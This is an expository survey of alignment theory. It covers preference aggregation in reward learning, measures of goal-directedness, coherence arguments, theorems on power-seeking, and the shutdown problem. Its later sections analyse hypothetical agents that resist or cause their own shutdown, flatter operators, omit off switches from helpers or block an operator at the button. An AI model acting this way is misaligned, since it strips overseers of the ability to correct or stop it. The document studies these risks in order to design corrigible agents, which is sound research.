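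A reward's excess loss is how much worse it predicts than the true pooled probabilities would. Dong and colleagues split this loss into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same, and *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no reward could fit. In the example, the best reward is constant whether it uses one feature or both, so the total loss is the same, but it is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with both.

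They prove that as features become richer, a lower bound on the first part falls and a lower bound on the second rises. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the total was often lowest for an intermediate number of features. However, adding features to those already available cannot raise the lowest attainable loss, because a reward can ignore any feature. If the measured loss rises, the cause must be the fitting procedure or a further restriction on the reward.

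### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

Training can select a bad reward even when the candidate set contains a suitable one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. Each voter compares responses by a linear function of their features. If every voter prefers one response to another, the trained reward should too.

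Their construction for linear rewards needs only four responses. Suppose two thirds of the weight in training is on helpfulness and one third on harmlessness:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P′ | 0.001 | 0.001 | about −0.002 |
| Q | 1.52 | −2.04 | about 0.52 |
| R | 1.88 | −2.75 | about 0.88 |

The voters disagree about every pair except P and P′, where both prefer P′. Since helpfulness has more weight, training favours R over Q and Q over the other two. Harmlessness falls faster than helpfulness rises from P to Q to R, so the linear reward that best matches the desired gaps is close to minus helpfulness minus harmlessness. This reward wrongly ranks P above P′, but the two are so close together that the error adds almost nothing to the loss.

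Helpfulness alone would be an acceptable reward here, as would any mixture of the two principles, since all of these rank P′ above P. They are all in the candidate set but fit the other comparisons less well. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible set does not solve the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width with suitably bounded parameters, they construct data on which every optimal reward reverses a unanimous preference.

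A linear reward trained on comparisons provably respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space uniformly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters differ. It can still contradict a majority. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but may need new comparisons to cover every direction.

### Goal-directedness relative to a class of utilities

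Behavioural data can also show how much a utility function helps to predict what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for this, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a single decision, the paper models an agent of limited competence as choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The choice is random when β is zero and approaches optimal as β grows. The score is the average log-probability of the system's actions under the best such model, minus the average under random guessing.

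In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets the maximum score, 0.69, and so does one that always moves away, because the definition allows negative β. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, since β adjusts to compensate.

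If the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any function in a chosen class achieves. Widening the class can therefore raise the score but never lower it:

| Mouse | Any utility over getting the cheese | Any utility over the cheese's position and the mouse's move |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
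| Always moves left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

The third mouse gets the cheese only by luck, but it gets the maximum score for goal-directedness if the class of utility functions includes one that rewards moving left. With a rich enough class of utility functions over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class includes an action-matching reward for that policy.

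A milder version of this effect appeared in an experiment on a grid with a cliff and a goal. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored policies that were optimal for each version. The score against the true reward fell as the goal grew, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high against a broad class of utility functions over positions, because the optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted them well.

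MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function, or else penalising complicated functions. They argue that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. But too narrow a class of utility functions can exclude the system's actual goal, so a low score may only mean that the researcher measured the wrong variables.

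## Arguments that capable agents must maximise expected utility

Measures of goal-directedness apply to systems that someone has already built and observed. A more ambitious argument tries to predict in advance that all sufficiently capable agents will maximise expected utility. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward an early version in 2007, and many writers on the risks of AI have relied on it since. Its steps are roughly these:

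1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility may follow a dominated plan, which is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Capable agents avoid dominated plans.
3. So capable agents maximise expected utility, for some utility function.
4. Agents that maximise expected utility tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because this helps with almost any goal.
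5. So capable agents are dangerous if their goals differ from ours.

In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. Step 1 is the usual answer. One of his examples is a traveller who always prefers the next city to the one she is in. She pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, so she ends up where she started but $150 poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

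Steps 3 and 4 are about different sets of utility functions. The utility function in step 3 could be any function at all, but step 4 is true only of utility functions that rank distant results in the world. An agent whose utility depends only on how it moves its arm in the next second has little reason to gather resources.

### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that step 3 is true of every agent, not only capable ones. A version of the action-matching reward, defined over whole histories, makes any behaviour optimal. His examples include a robot that twitches at random and a program that always picks the option labelled "A". Each maximises the expected value of some utility function, but neither gathers resources or resists shutdown. The traveller may also be maximising expected utility, if she wanted a round trip.

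Shah also imagines a universe without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. The AI would presumably be as dangerous there as in ours. But it would never face a lottery, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms would require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. Nobody would infer from transitivity alone that an AI will take over the world. The danger must therefore come from which outcomes the AI ranks highly, which the axioms don't restrict.

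Shah thinks that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but that this is a prediction about people and does not follow from the axioms. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* mildly criticises the objection, which it considers technically sound, for missing an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

Training might provide such a connection. One reader of Shah's essay replied that reinforcement learning that scores an agent by later results will penalise it for paying to go round in circles, even if this behaviour would be optimal under some utility function over histories. That is a good reason to expect trained agents not to behave like the traveller. But it adds a premise about how developers train AI systems, and Shah's point was that the argument needs such a premise.

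Another possibility is to consider only simple policies. An arbitrary policy needs a table with a separate entry for every possible history. Such a table wouldn't fit in the physical universe, so any agent that people can build must follow a simpler policy. But this restriction doesn't exclude the twitching robot, which needs only motors and a random number generator.

### States, histories and an ice cream

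In 2019 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked how outcomes would have to be defined for step 3 to be informative. If outcomes are whole histories, any observed behaviour is coherent. If they are momentary states of the world, the traveller is incoherent, but so are many sensible people. One of Ngo's examples is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No momentary state of the world shows for certain whether she has succeeded, because records of past readers might be lost or false.

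Ngo also shows that seemingly incoherent behaviour can be coherent even if outcomes are momentary states. An agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything. If an observer doesn't know an agent's beliefs, any finite series of actions can be made reasonable by attributing strange enough beliefs to it. And no one ever returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and have new memories. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later seems inconsistent, but by accepting she reaches a new state, in which she has an ice cream and remembers refusing one. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but no axiom requires an agent to ignore them. Ngo concludes that it is better to ask directly how goal-directed an agent is, and to accept that this question is partly subjective.

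A reader of Ngo's essay proposed treating two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process, such as a person or a training algorithm, is likely to distinguish between them. Nobody cares exactly how a robot twitches, so no utility function over these outcomes could single out one pattern of twitches. This makes step 3 informative, but the information now comes mostly from facts about which histories people and training algorithms distinguish, rather than from the theorem.

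### Pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function. She argues that coherence is still relevant, because an argument can give us reason to expect some kinds of behaviour more than others without ruling any out.

She mainly argues that coherence depends on the preferences an agent really has, which may differ from those an observer could invent for it. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We expect the second couple to drive off once they agree.

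In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. Some utility function ranks this sequence above all others. But if the program prefers its user to have more money and a better membership, it has a reason to change how it chooses. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and rivals that waste less may replace it.

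Grace expects such changes to alter an agent's preferences only slightly. Suppose an agent has no settled preference about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue balls than to start valuing some complicated sequence of trades. It will also waste less, and so pursue its aims more forcefully.

She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument assumes that AI systems start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. If they do, pressure for coherence would sharpen those goals, but the goals would have to come from training.

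The pressure may also be easier to satisfy than the example of the balls suggests. An agent without a settled price might buy a red ball for 14 blue balls and later sell it for 11, losing 3. The agent could prevent this by settling on a price of 12, or just by refusing to sell a ball for less than it paid.

### Whether any theorem supports the first step

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley used a general rule of this kind in an attack on step 1. He went through the theorems that writers on AI cite in its support and argued that none of them establishes it:

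- The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from axioms, and make no mention of dominated plans.
- *Dutch book* theorems do concern sure losses from a set of bets, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.
- Wald's theorem concerns dominated plans, but assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive.

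The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments for the separate axioms, such as Gustafsson's. They rely on assumptions about how an agent would behave when someone offers it a series of trades, so they are not theorems. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so the whole case depends on that axiom.

Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The person choosing prefers neither, and she still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. This can lose her money if she is offered the egg or a second choice, between the album and the egg minus a dollar. She may move on to the second choice, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. She may then take the egg minus a dollar, because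 she doesn't prefer the album to that. She would then have a dollar less than if she had taken the egg at first.

But her preferences never require this. Thornley proposes the rule "never choose an option that is worse than one I have already turned down". Under this rule, she must take the album once she has turned down the egg. He shows that she can always follow the rule without acting against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. She turns down the egg only if at least one of the two later options is no worse than it. If the rule excludes one of them for being worse than the egg, the other can't be worse than the excluded one, because then both would be worse than the egg and she would not have turned it down.

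The rule does not prevent every dominated plan, however. Suppose a coin toss decides which offer she receives:

| Coin | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Egg plus a dollar | Album |
| Tails | Egg | Album plus a dollar |

She might plan to take the album on heads and the egg on tails. This plan never breaks the rule, because she doesn't prefer the option she turns down, whichever way the coin lands. But the opposite plan gives her the same even chance of the egg or the album, plus a dollar for certain. To avoid missing out on the dollar, she must compare whole plans before the toss.

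An agent that always did so would come close to satisfying step 1. By the fungibility theorem, if a set of utility functions describes its preferences and it may randomise, its plan is optimal for some mixture of those functions. But its preferences remain incomplete, so Thornley is right that avoiding dominated plans doesn't require an agent to rank every pair of options. Even an agent that plans its whole life at once maximises only a mixture of the values it already had, so if none of those values gave it a reason to seek power, the theorem doesn't imply that it has one.

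### Whether capable agents would avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument in the same year and rejected all its main premises, though he thinks weaker versions may survive. He notes that even if money pumps succeed against violations of the other axioms, nobody has found one for continuity. The closest substitute shows only that an agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of some bad outcome. An AI that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might do this, and its designers might not want to change it.

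Bales also doubts that capable agents would avoid all exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. To exploit a cycle, a rival must know about it, want to take advantage of it, and have the right goods to trade. A determined rival can usually lie or make threats, and maximising expected utility does not protect against either.

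Removing cyclic preferences also has drawbacks. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, although its designer thinks A is worse. Checking every choice against a detailed model of the world would also take an unrealistic amount of computation. Bales concludes that competition and training may push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, especially where exploitation is a real danger, but will probably not make them full expected utility maximisers.

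Bales's final objection is the same as Shah's, and he concludes that a theorist has to restrict the utility functions before predicting anything. He suggests looking to current training methods for such restrictions, or arguing that successful agents will tend to have simple utility functions. That seems right, but the argument then loses its original attraction, which was that it appeared to need almost no knowledge of how AI systems work.

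### A theorem about final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell take the opposite view, that coherence arguments were always about utility over some specific kind of thing. In 2024 they illustrated this with a simple theorem whose candidate set is fixed in advance. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps in a deterministic world, and its utility depends only on its final state. Since the agent gets no utility from its route or actions themselves, the action-matching construction is unavailable.

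Suppose that, one step before the end, the agent's plan is to go from P to M when N is also available, and from Q to N when M is also available. The plan is optimal only if

- u(M) ≥ u(N), because of the choice at P, and
- u(N) ≥ u(M), because of the choice at Q.

So M and N must have equal utility. If they are the only possible end states, the utility function is constant and every plan is optimal. If the agent could also end in a third state, O, but never chooses to, then utilities of 1 for M, 1 for N and 0 for O make the plan optimal. In that case the choices show only that the agent is indifferent between M and N.

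The same reasoning works at earlier steps if we replace each available state with the end state the plan reaches from it. Every choice then gives an inequality between two end states. Constant utility functions are the only ones that fit the plan if and only if chains of these inequalities lead from every end state to every other. For example, suppose the agent can go anywhere at each step but always stays where it is. Each state must then be at least as good as all the others, so they all have the same utility.

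The theorem also applies to imperfect agents. If each choice may fall short of the best by up to ε, the utilities of M and N can differ by at most ε. The theorem involves no trades or adversaries, so the objection that nobody is going to money-pump an AI doesn't apply to it. Wentworth and Lorell add that an agent with other kinds of preferences, such as incomplete ones, still reveals preferences through its choices, and that coherence arguments apply to those revealed preferences.

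This is a good answer to the claim that coherence arguments are always empty. However, the result assumes, without establishing, that capable agents care only about final states. If utility may also depend on the last move, an action-matching function again makes the plan uniquely optimal. The case for danger therefore needs a separate reason to think that an AI will care mainly about distant results. Training that rewards a system for completing long tasks may provide one.

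The proof also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the proof fails without this assumption, partly because an agent might then choose a state to store information for later. Real agents are always uncertain about parts of the world, so applying the result to them relies on a more general theorem that Wentworth and Lorell expect to hold but have not proved.

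### Counting utility functions

Other researchers start from the claim that an agent maximises some utility function, and try to show that the function is probably a worrying one because worrying ones are more common. Suppose that going left leads to end state X, while going right leads to a choice between Y and Z. Of the six strict rankings of these end states, two put X first and four put Y or Z first, so going right is best under most rankings. If X means that someone has switched the agent off, the same count suggests that most goals favour staying on.

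The result depends on how finely we divide the end states. If Y and Z differ only in the colour of a wall, we might treat them as one state, and going right is then best under only half of the possible rankings. If we distinguish nine colours, going right is best under nine tenths of the rankings.

Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a range of environments with suitable symmetries, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. "Most" is measured over all the ways of shuffling any given assignment of rewards among the states. If one action leads to more options than another, and the smaller set of options matches part of the larger one, at least half of these shuffles favour the larger set.

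The action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal, though. The paper measures a position's power by how well an optimal agent could do from it, averaged over randomly drawn rewards. In one of its examples, moving north leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and moving north-east to one with a power of 2/3, yet moving north is less likely to be optimal. So the claim that optimal policies tend to seek power is not true by definition, and its proof needs conditions on the environment.

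Real agents are rarely optimal, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to a wide range of other agents. The extended result requires only that changing some parameter can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to a larger one. In a simple example, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent chooses A if it is 1 and B otherwise. The agent therefore chooses B for five of the six values, although it isn't maximising anything. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that chooses A for every value, because that agent isn't retargetable.

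### Random goals and kinds of power

In 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that several of these theorems don't show what is claimed for them, and give no strong support to worries about catastrophic risk. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that they rely on narrow assumptions, such as that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, but tries to preserve what is true in them with a more general model.

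Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility over at least three final outcomes, with a utility function drawn at random. He assumes only that the draw treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all the outcomes. He then compares positions by the lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about from each.

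If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to prefer it. The extra lotteries never make the position worse, and some utility functions favour one of them. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the random agent is almost certain to prefer it. Tarsney suggests that survival usually fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could do nothing and thereby bring about whatever would have happened without it. This assumes that outcomes don't include whether the agent obeyed an order to shut down. If they do, an agent that disobeys can't bring about the outcome in which it obeyed.

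Few real choices involve one set that contains another, since taking one opportunity usually means giving up others. So Tarsney also asks whether a larger set is attractive when it contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one. This is how the choice of Y or Z compares with X alone, and there the larger set is favoured by most rankings. But in one of his examples the advantage disappears:

| Choice | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
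|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers two lotteries, and swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first into the lottery from going up. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it has the opposite preference. A random agent is equally likely to do either, so the second lottery makes no difference.

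Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0, has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second, while one that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0, gets 1/3 and 1/2. So the better position depends on how easy the agent is to please, even when we know nothing about which outcomes it likes.

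These limits matter less for an agent that could gain almost complete control. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position is better under any utility function. If an AI had a good chance of getting close to absolute power, most goals would give it a reason to try, unless it already expected a very good outcome or the attempt would set back its goals too much. In a world with many strong rivals, the theory predicts much less.

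### From a count to a probability

Turner infers from the theorems that a capable agent would very probably resist correction, because most goals conflict with ours. This treats a proportion of goals as a probability, which is justified only if training gives goals roughly the same weights as the count does. In the earlier choice between X on the left and Y or Z on the right, the agent goes right with probability 2/3 if training produces each of the six rankings with equal probability. If training instead produces the two rankings with X on top 45% of the time each, and the other four 2.5% of the time each, that probability falls to 0.1, even though going right is still best under four of the six rankings.

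The agent with a parameter from 1 to 6 is a similar case. Five of its six settings lead to B, but a designer who wants A will choose the sixth. Developers do not pick reward functions at random either, and the training data, algorithm and network structure all affect which goals a system acquires. These influences can also make power-seeking more likely than a count suggests, for example if developers train a system on tasks it can complete only by gaining resources.

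Tarsney's assumption that the draw treats all outcomes alike is meant to express ignorance about an agent's goals. Someone who knows nothing about how an AI was trained might reasonably start there, but should revise the estimate after learning anything about its training. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are random or close to it, but he points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks the case for catastrophic risk also depends on how hard it is to be confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed any such tendency, and he considers it unclear whether this will be hard.

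## Designing agents that accept shutdown

If training might leave an agent with a tendency to seek power, its designers will want to be able to switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked whether a utility function could guarantee this for an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a function that would make the agent work usefully until somebody pressed the button and then shut down, without giving it any incentive to cause or prevent the press.

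An agent that cooperates with correction is called *corrigible*. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the wider requirements for corrigibility: the agent tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it, doesn't deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control as the system changes. *Human Control* (2023) uses a different standard. The agent makes one decision before a human decides whether to order a shutdown and another afterwards, and it solves the shutdown problem if the human's expected utility is not negative.

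### Rewarding the plan, or paying for the shutdown

The utility function that Soares and colleagues wanted exists in one sense, because an action-matching reward can make the whole desired plan optimal, including the agent's behavior around the shutdown button. But as with the chess program, the designer could write this function only by already knowing the right action in every situation.

A designer could instead take an ordinary utility function for work and add a large penalty for touching the shutdown button. The agent could still flatter the operator so that she never wants to press it, or build a helper to guard it. The designer would have to anticipate each trick and add a penalty for it.

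Another approach is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose a warehouse robot expects a utility of 10 from a full day's work. If it gets less than 10 for shutting down when the button is pressed, it has a reason to prevent the press, and if it gets more, it has a reason to cause one. Only a reward of exactly 10 makes it indifferent, and that figure changes with the utility the robot expects from continuing to work.

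Soares and colleagues therefore examined functions that adjust the payment automatically, an idea of Armstrong's. Let W be the robot's expected utility from work if nobody presses the button, and S its expected utility from shutting down if somebody does. Both depend on what the robot does beforehand. If the probability of a press is p, and the robot receives an extra W − S after a press, its overall expected utility is

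(1 − p)W + p(S + W − S) = W.

The probability no longer appears, so the robot gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely. But S no longer appears either, so the robot prepares for the day as if nobody will ever press the button. If it builds a helper, it will leave out the helper's off switch whenever that saves a little effort. It also won't put any effort into repairing its own button.

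The formula has a subtler flaw, because W is the expected utility *given* that nobody presses the button. Suppose a project is equally likely to succeed, with a utility of 10, or fail, with a utility of 0. W is then 5. If the robot can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the project fails, W rises to 10, so the robot still has an incentive to cause presses. Basing the utility added after a press on what would have happened with the button disconnected removes this incentive, but the robot still has no reason to give its helper an off switch. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of their candidate functions met all their requirements.

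### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 Elliott Thornley, whose criticism of coherence theorems appeared a year earlier, proved three theorems about why the problem is hard. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that:

- the agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive;
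- it likes higher chances of better lotteries;
- it doesn't mind moving probability between lotteries it considers equally good;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices;
- it doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. Suppose continuing to work has utility 10 and shutting down has utility 4. If the operator will press the button with probability 0.5 unless the agent interferes, not interfering has an expected utility of 7. Reducing the probability to 0.1 gives 9.4, and raising it to 0.9 gives 4.6.

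Thorstad objects that no one has asked this agent to shut down. He compares it to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the consequences may want to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes will also see a difference between ignoring a request and obeying it, which violates the last of Thornley's assumptions.

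Both replies assume an agent that cares about people's welfare or wishes, but a shutdown button is most needed when training has failed to produce such an agent. Thorstad accepts that his objection would not apply to an agent without this concern. But he argues that Thornley's theorem gives no reason to expect an agent so indifferent that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

### Three options and no utility function

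By the first theorem, an agent that neither causes nor prevents the press must have no preference between what follows a press and what follows without one. If its preferences are complete, that means indifference, which doesn't work when there are more than two outcomes. Consider three ways the warehouse robot's day could go:

- A: it works until evening and fills 100 orders.
- A-minus: it works until evening and fills 99 orders.
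- B: it shuts down at noon with 50 orders filled.

A competent robot prefers A to A-minus. To accept shutdown, it should have no preference between A and B, or between A-minus and B. No utility function can represent all three of these attitudes, because it would need u(A) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A-minus). Then u(A) = u(A-minus), which contradicts the preference for A.

Thornley's second theorem generalizes this point: an agent with complete preferences that discriminates finely enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. According to the third, more patient agents will give up more to get the state they prefer. Thornley's remedy is to drop completeness, so that B is *unranked* against both A and A-minus. Improving A-minus to A then doesn't make it better than B. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025)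 also argues for incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which an AI can block or cause its own shutdown, and requires that preferences about shutdown and preferences about everything else be independent of each other.

There are five ways to complete the robot's preferences, and a different utility function can describe each of them:

| Completion, best first | Choice from all three |
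|---|---|
| B, A, A-minus | B |
| A and B equal, then A-minus | A or B |
| A, B, A-minus | A |
| A, then B and A-minus equal | A |
| A, A-minus, B | A |

All five completions rank A above A-minus, because a completion keeps every strict preference. So if the robot could have had A, A-minus or B, its behaviour fits some completion if it ends up with A or B, but none if it ends up with A-minus.

### Losing by small swaps

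An agent with these preferences can end up with A-minus by accident when it could have kept A. Suppose it starts with A, may swap A for B, and may then swap B for A-minus. This is the *single-souring money pump*, with the same structure as the offers of the Fabergé egg, the wedding album and the egg minus a dollar. If the agent decides each swap separately by tossing a coin, it ends up with A-minus a quarter of the time.

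A more cautious agent swaps only when it strictly prefers what it would get. It keeps A here. But if the order is reversed, so that it starts with A-minus and could swap that for B and then B for A, it refuses the first swap and never reaches A.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences would do better by committing to more complete ones. They compared the agent to two people sharing a pizza, each with a veto over any change of topping. Both people would gain by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes.

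Suppose that on 40 days in 100 the agent starts with A-minus and can swap it for B, and on the other 60 it starts with B and can swap it for A. If it refuses every unranked swap, it ends up with A-minus on 40 days and B on 60. Instead, it could commit to swapping A-minus for B, and draw lots once at the start to decide whether it will also swap B for A, with a probability of 2/3 that it will. On average, it then still ends up with B on 60 days, but has A instead of A-minus on the other 40.

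After the draw, a utility function describes how the agent trades. If the agent accepts both kinds of swap, it ranks A above B and B above A-minus. If it accepts only the first, its behaviour is consistent with valuing A and B equally and A-minus less. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, which would be a problem for Thornley's proposal.

They acknowledged an oddity in their agent, which thinks ahead when it commits itself but not when it trades. Thornley replied that an agent can accept both swaps without changing its preferences if it foresees the second offer. If it doesn't, it won't know that it has lost anything, so the loss gives it no motive to change. A designer or a training process might still complete the agent's preferences. Thornley also conceded that an agent may have no particular reason to keep its preferences incomplete.

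### Petersen's rule for choosing plans

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) answers Wentworth and Lorell with a general rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. The agent first rules out every available plan that is worse than another available plan, or exactly as good as one it has already ruled out. It may then pick any remaining plan that was not strictly worse than another plan available earlier.

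In the single-souring pump, this has the same effect as Thornley's rule for the egg and the album, so an agent that has swapped A for B keeps B. In the reversed pump, refusing both swaps leads to A-minus and accepting both leads to A, so the agent accepts the first swap and then either keeps B or takes A.

Petersen distinguishes pumps that force a loss on the agent from those that merely permit one. To rule out the first kind, the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. It is enough that no cycle of its weak preferences contains a strict one, a condition weaker than transitivity that also guarantees the existence of a completion. To rule out the second kind, the agent has to look ahead, and Petersen considers three ways of doing so:

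- A *naive* agent picks the best-looking plan at each step and may reconsider later. It avoids dominated plans under certainty. It also does so under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- A *sophisticated* agent works backwards from its predicted later choices, and considers each possibility separately when several are acceptable. It avoids dominated plans without that proviso.
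- A *resolute* agent chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it, so it never carries out a plan that was dominated at the outset.

The proofs assume finitely many plans, stable preferences and precise probabilities. Under those assumptions, they show that an agent can avoid dominated plans without being a utility maximiser.

An agent following the rule might still lose its incompleteness one choice at a time, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. He gives formal results for an agent that discovers choices it had never considered. If these choices lead only to outcomes it already knew about, it remains as free as before to pick among the acceptable ones, but new outcomes can restrict it. For instance, an agent that turned down A for B may discover that it can swap B for A-minus. Since it could have had A, the rule requires it to keep B, although B and A-minus are unranked.

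Petersen proves a limit on this effect. He sorts the outcomes into classes so that two outcomes are ranked against each other exactly when they are in the same class. The agent can then still choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, however many choices it faces. Here the classes are {A, A-minus} and {B}, and the agent can still choose either A or B.

The theorem assumes that preferences are transitive, that no chance events occur, and that the outcomes can be sorted in this way. Many ordinary preferences fail the last condition. The person torn between the egg and the album would rather have both than either one. "Both" would then belong in the egg's class and the album's class, so the egg and the album would share a class even though they are unranked. Thornley's later proposal avoids this difficulty because it never ranks outcomes with different shutdown times.

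### Following a plan that fits one completion

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that trammelling does not occur at all for an agent that knows what choices may lie ahead. They use the example of a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, and its walk fits a completion of its preferences that ranks hay above water. But it could just as well have picked the water, so its choice doesn't show that it prefers hay.

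The robot may have no preference between A and B without considering them equally good, and its other choices could confirm this. It might pick B over A today and A over B tomorrow. If it considered them equally good, it would always pick an improved B over A, but it might still pick A. Some utility function fits each single run, but no single function fits the robot's full pattern of choices. An agent with complete preferences could have produced any given run, so one reader suggested that designers might as well build that agent. However, it could behave quite differently from the robot in other runs.

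In the comments, Wentworth objected that operators care about what the agent does after it has picked a plan. He imagined an agent that makes an arbitrary choice when someone turns it on, then works single-mindedly to ensure that the button is pressed, or that it isn't. All the trammelling would then happen at the first step, and the agent would still interfere with the operator's control of the button, even though it might have chosen differently.

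The warehouse robot shows how both of them can be right. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the operator reaches for the button at noon, and the robot can block her at the cost of one order. Its two plans lead to different lotteries:

| Plan | Operator doesn't reach (0.8) | Operator reaches (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Let her press | A | B |
| Block her | A | A-minus |

The plans differ only in whether B or A-minus follows when the operator reaches to shut the robot down, and the robot ranks neither above the other. Petersen's rule therefore allows either plan. A robot with the completion "A, A-minus, B" *must* block her, so incomplete preferences do change what a robot is required to do. But if the robot with incomplete preferences picks the second plan, it will resist her just the same.

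Another reader described a case where the rule leaves no such freedom. Suppose an agent can take A-minus now, or take B with the option of swapping it for A later. The acceptable plans end in A or B, and both begin with taking B, so the agent reliably chooses B over A-minus. If taking B means someone presses the button, the agent has a reason to cause the press.

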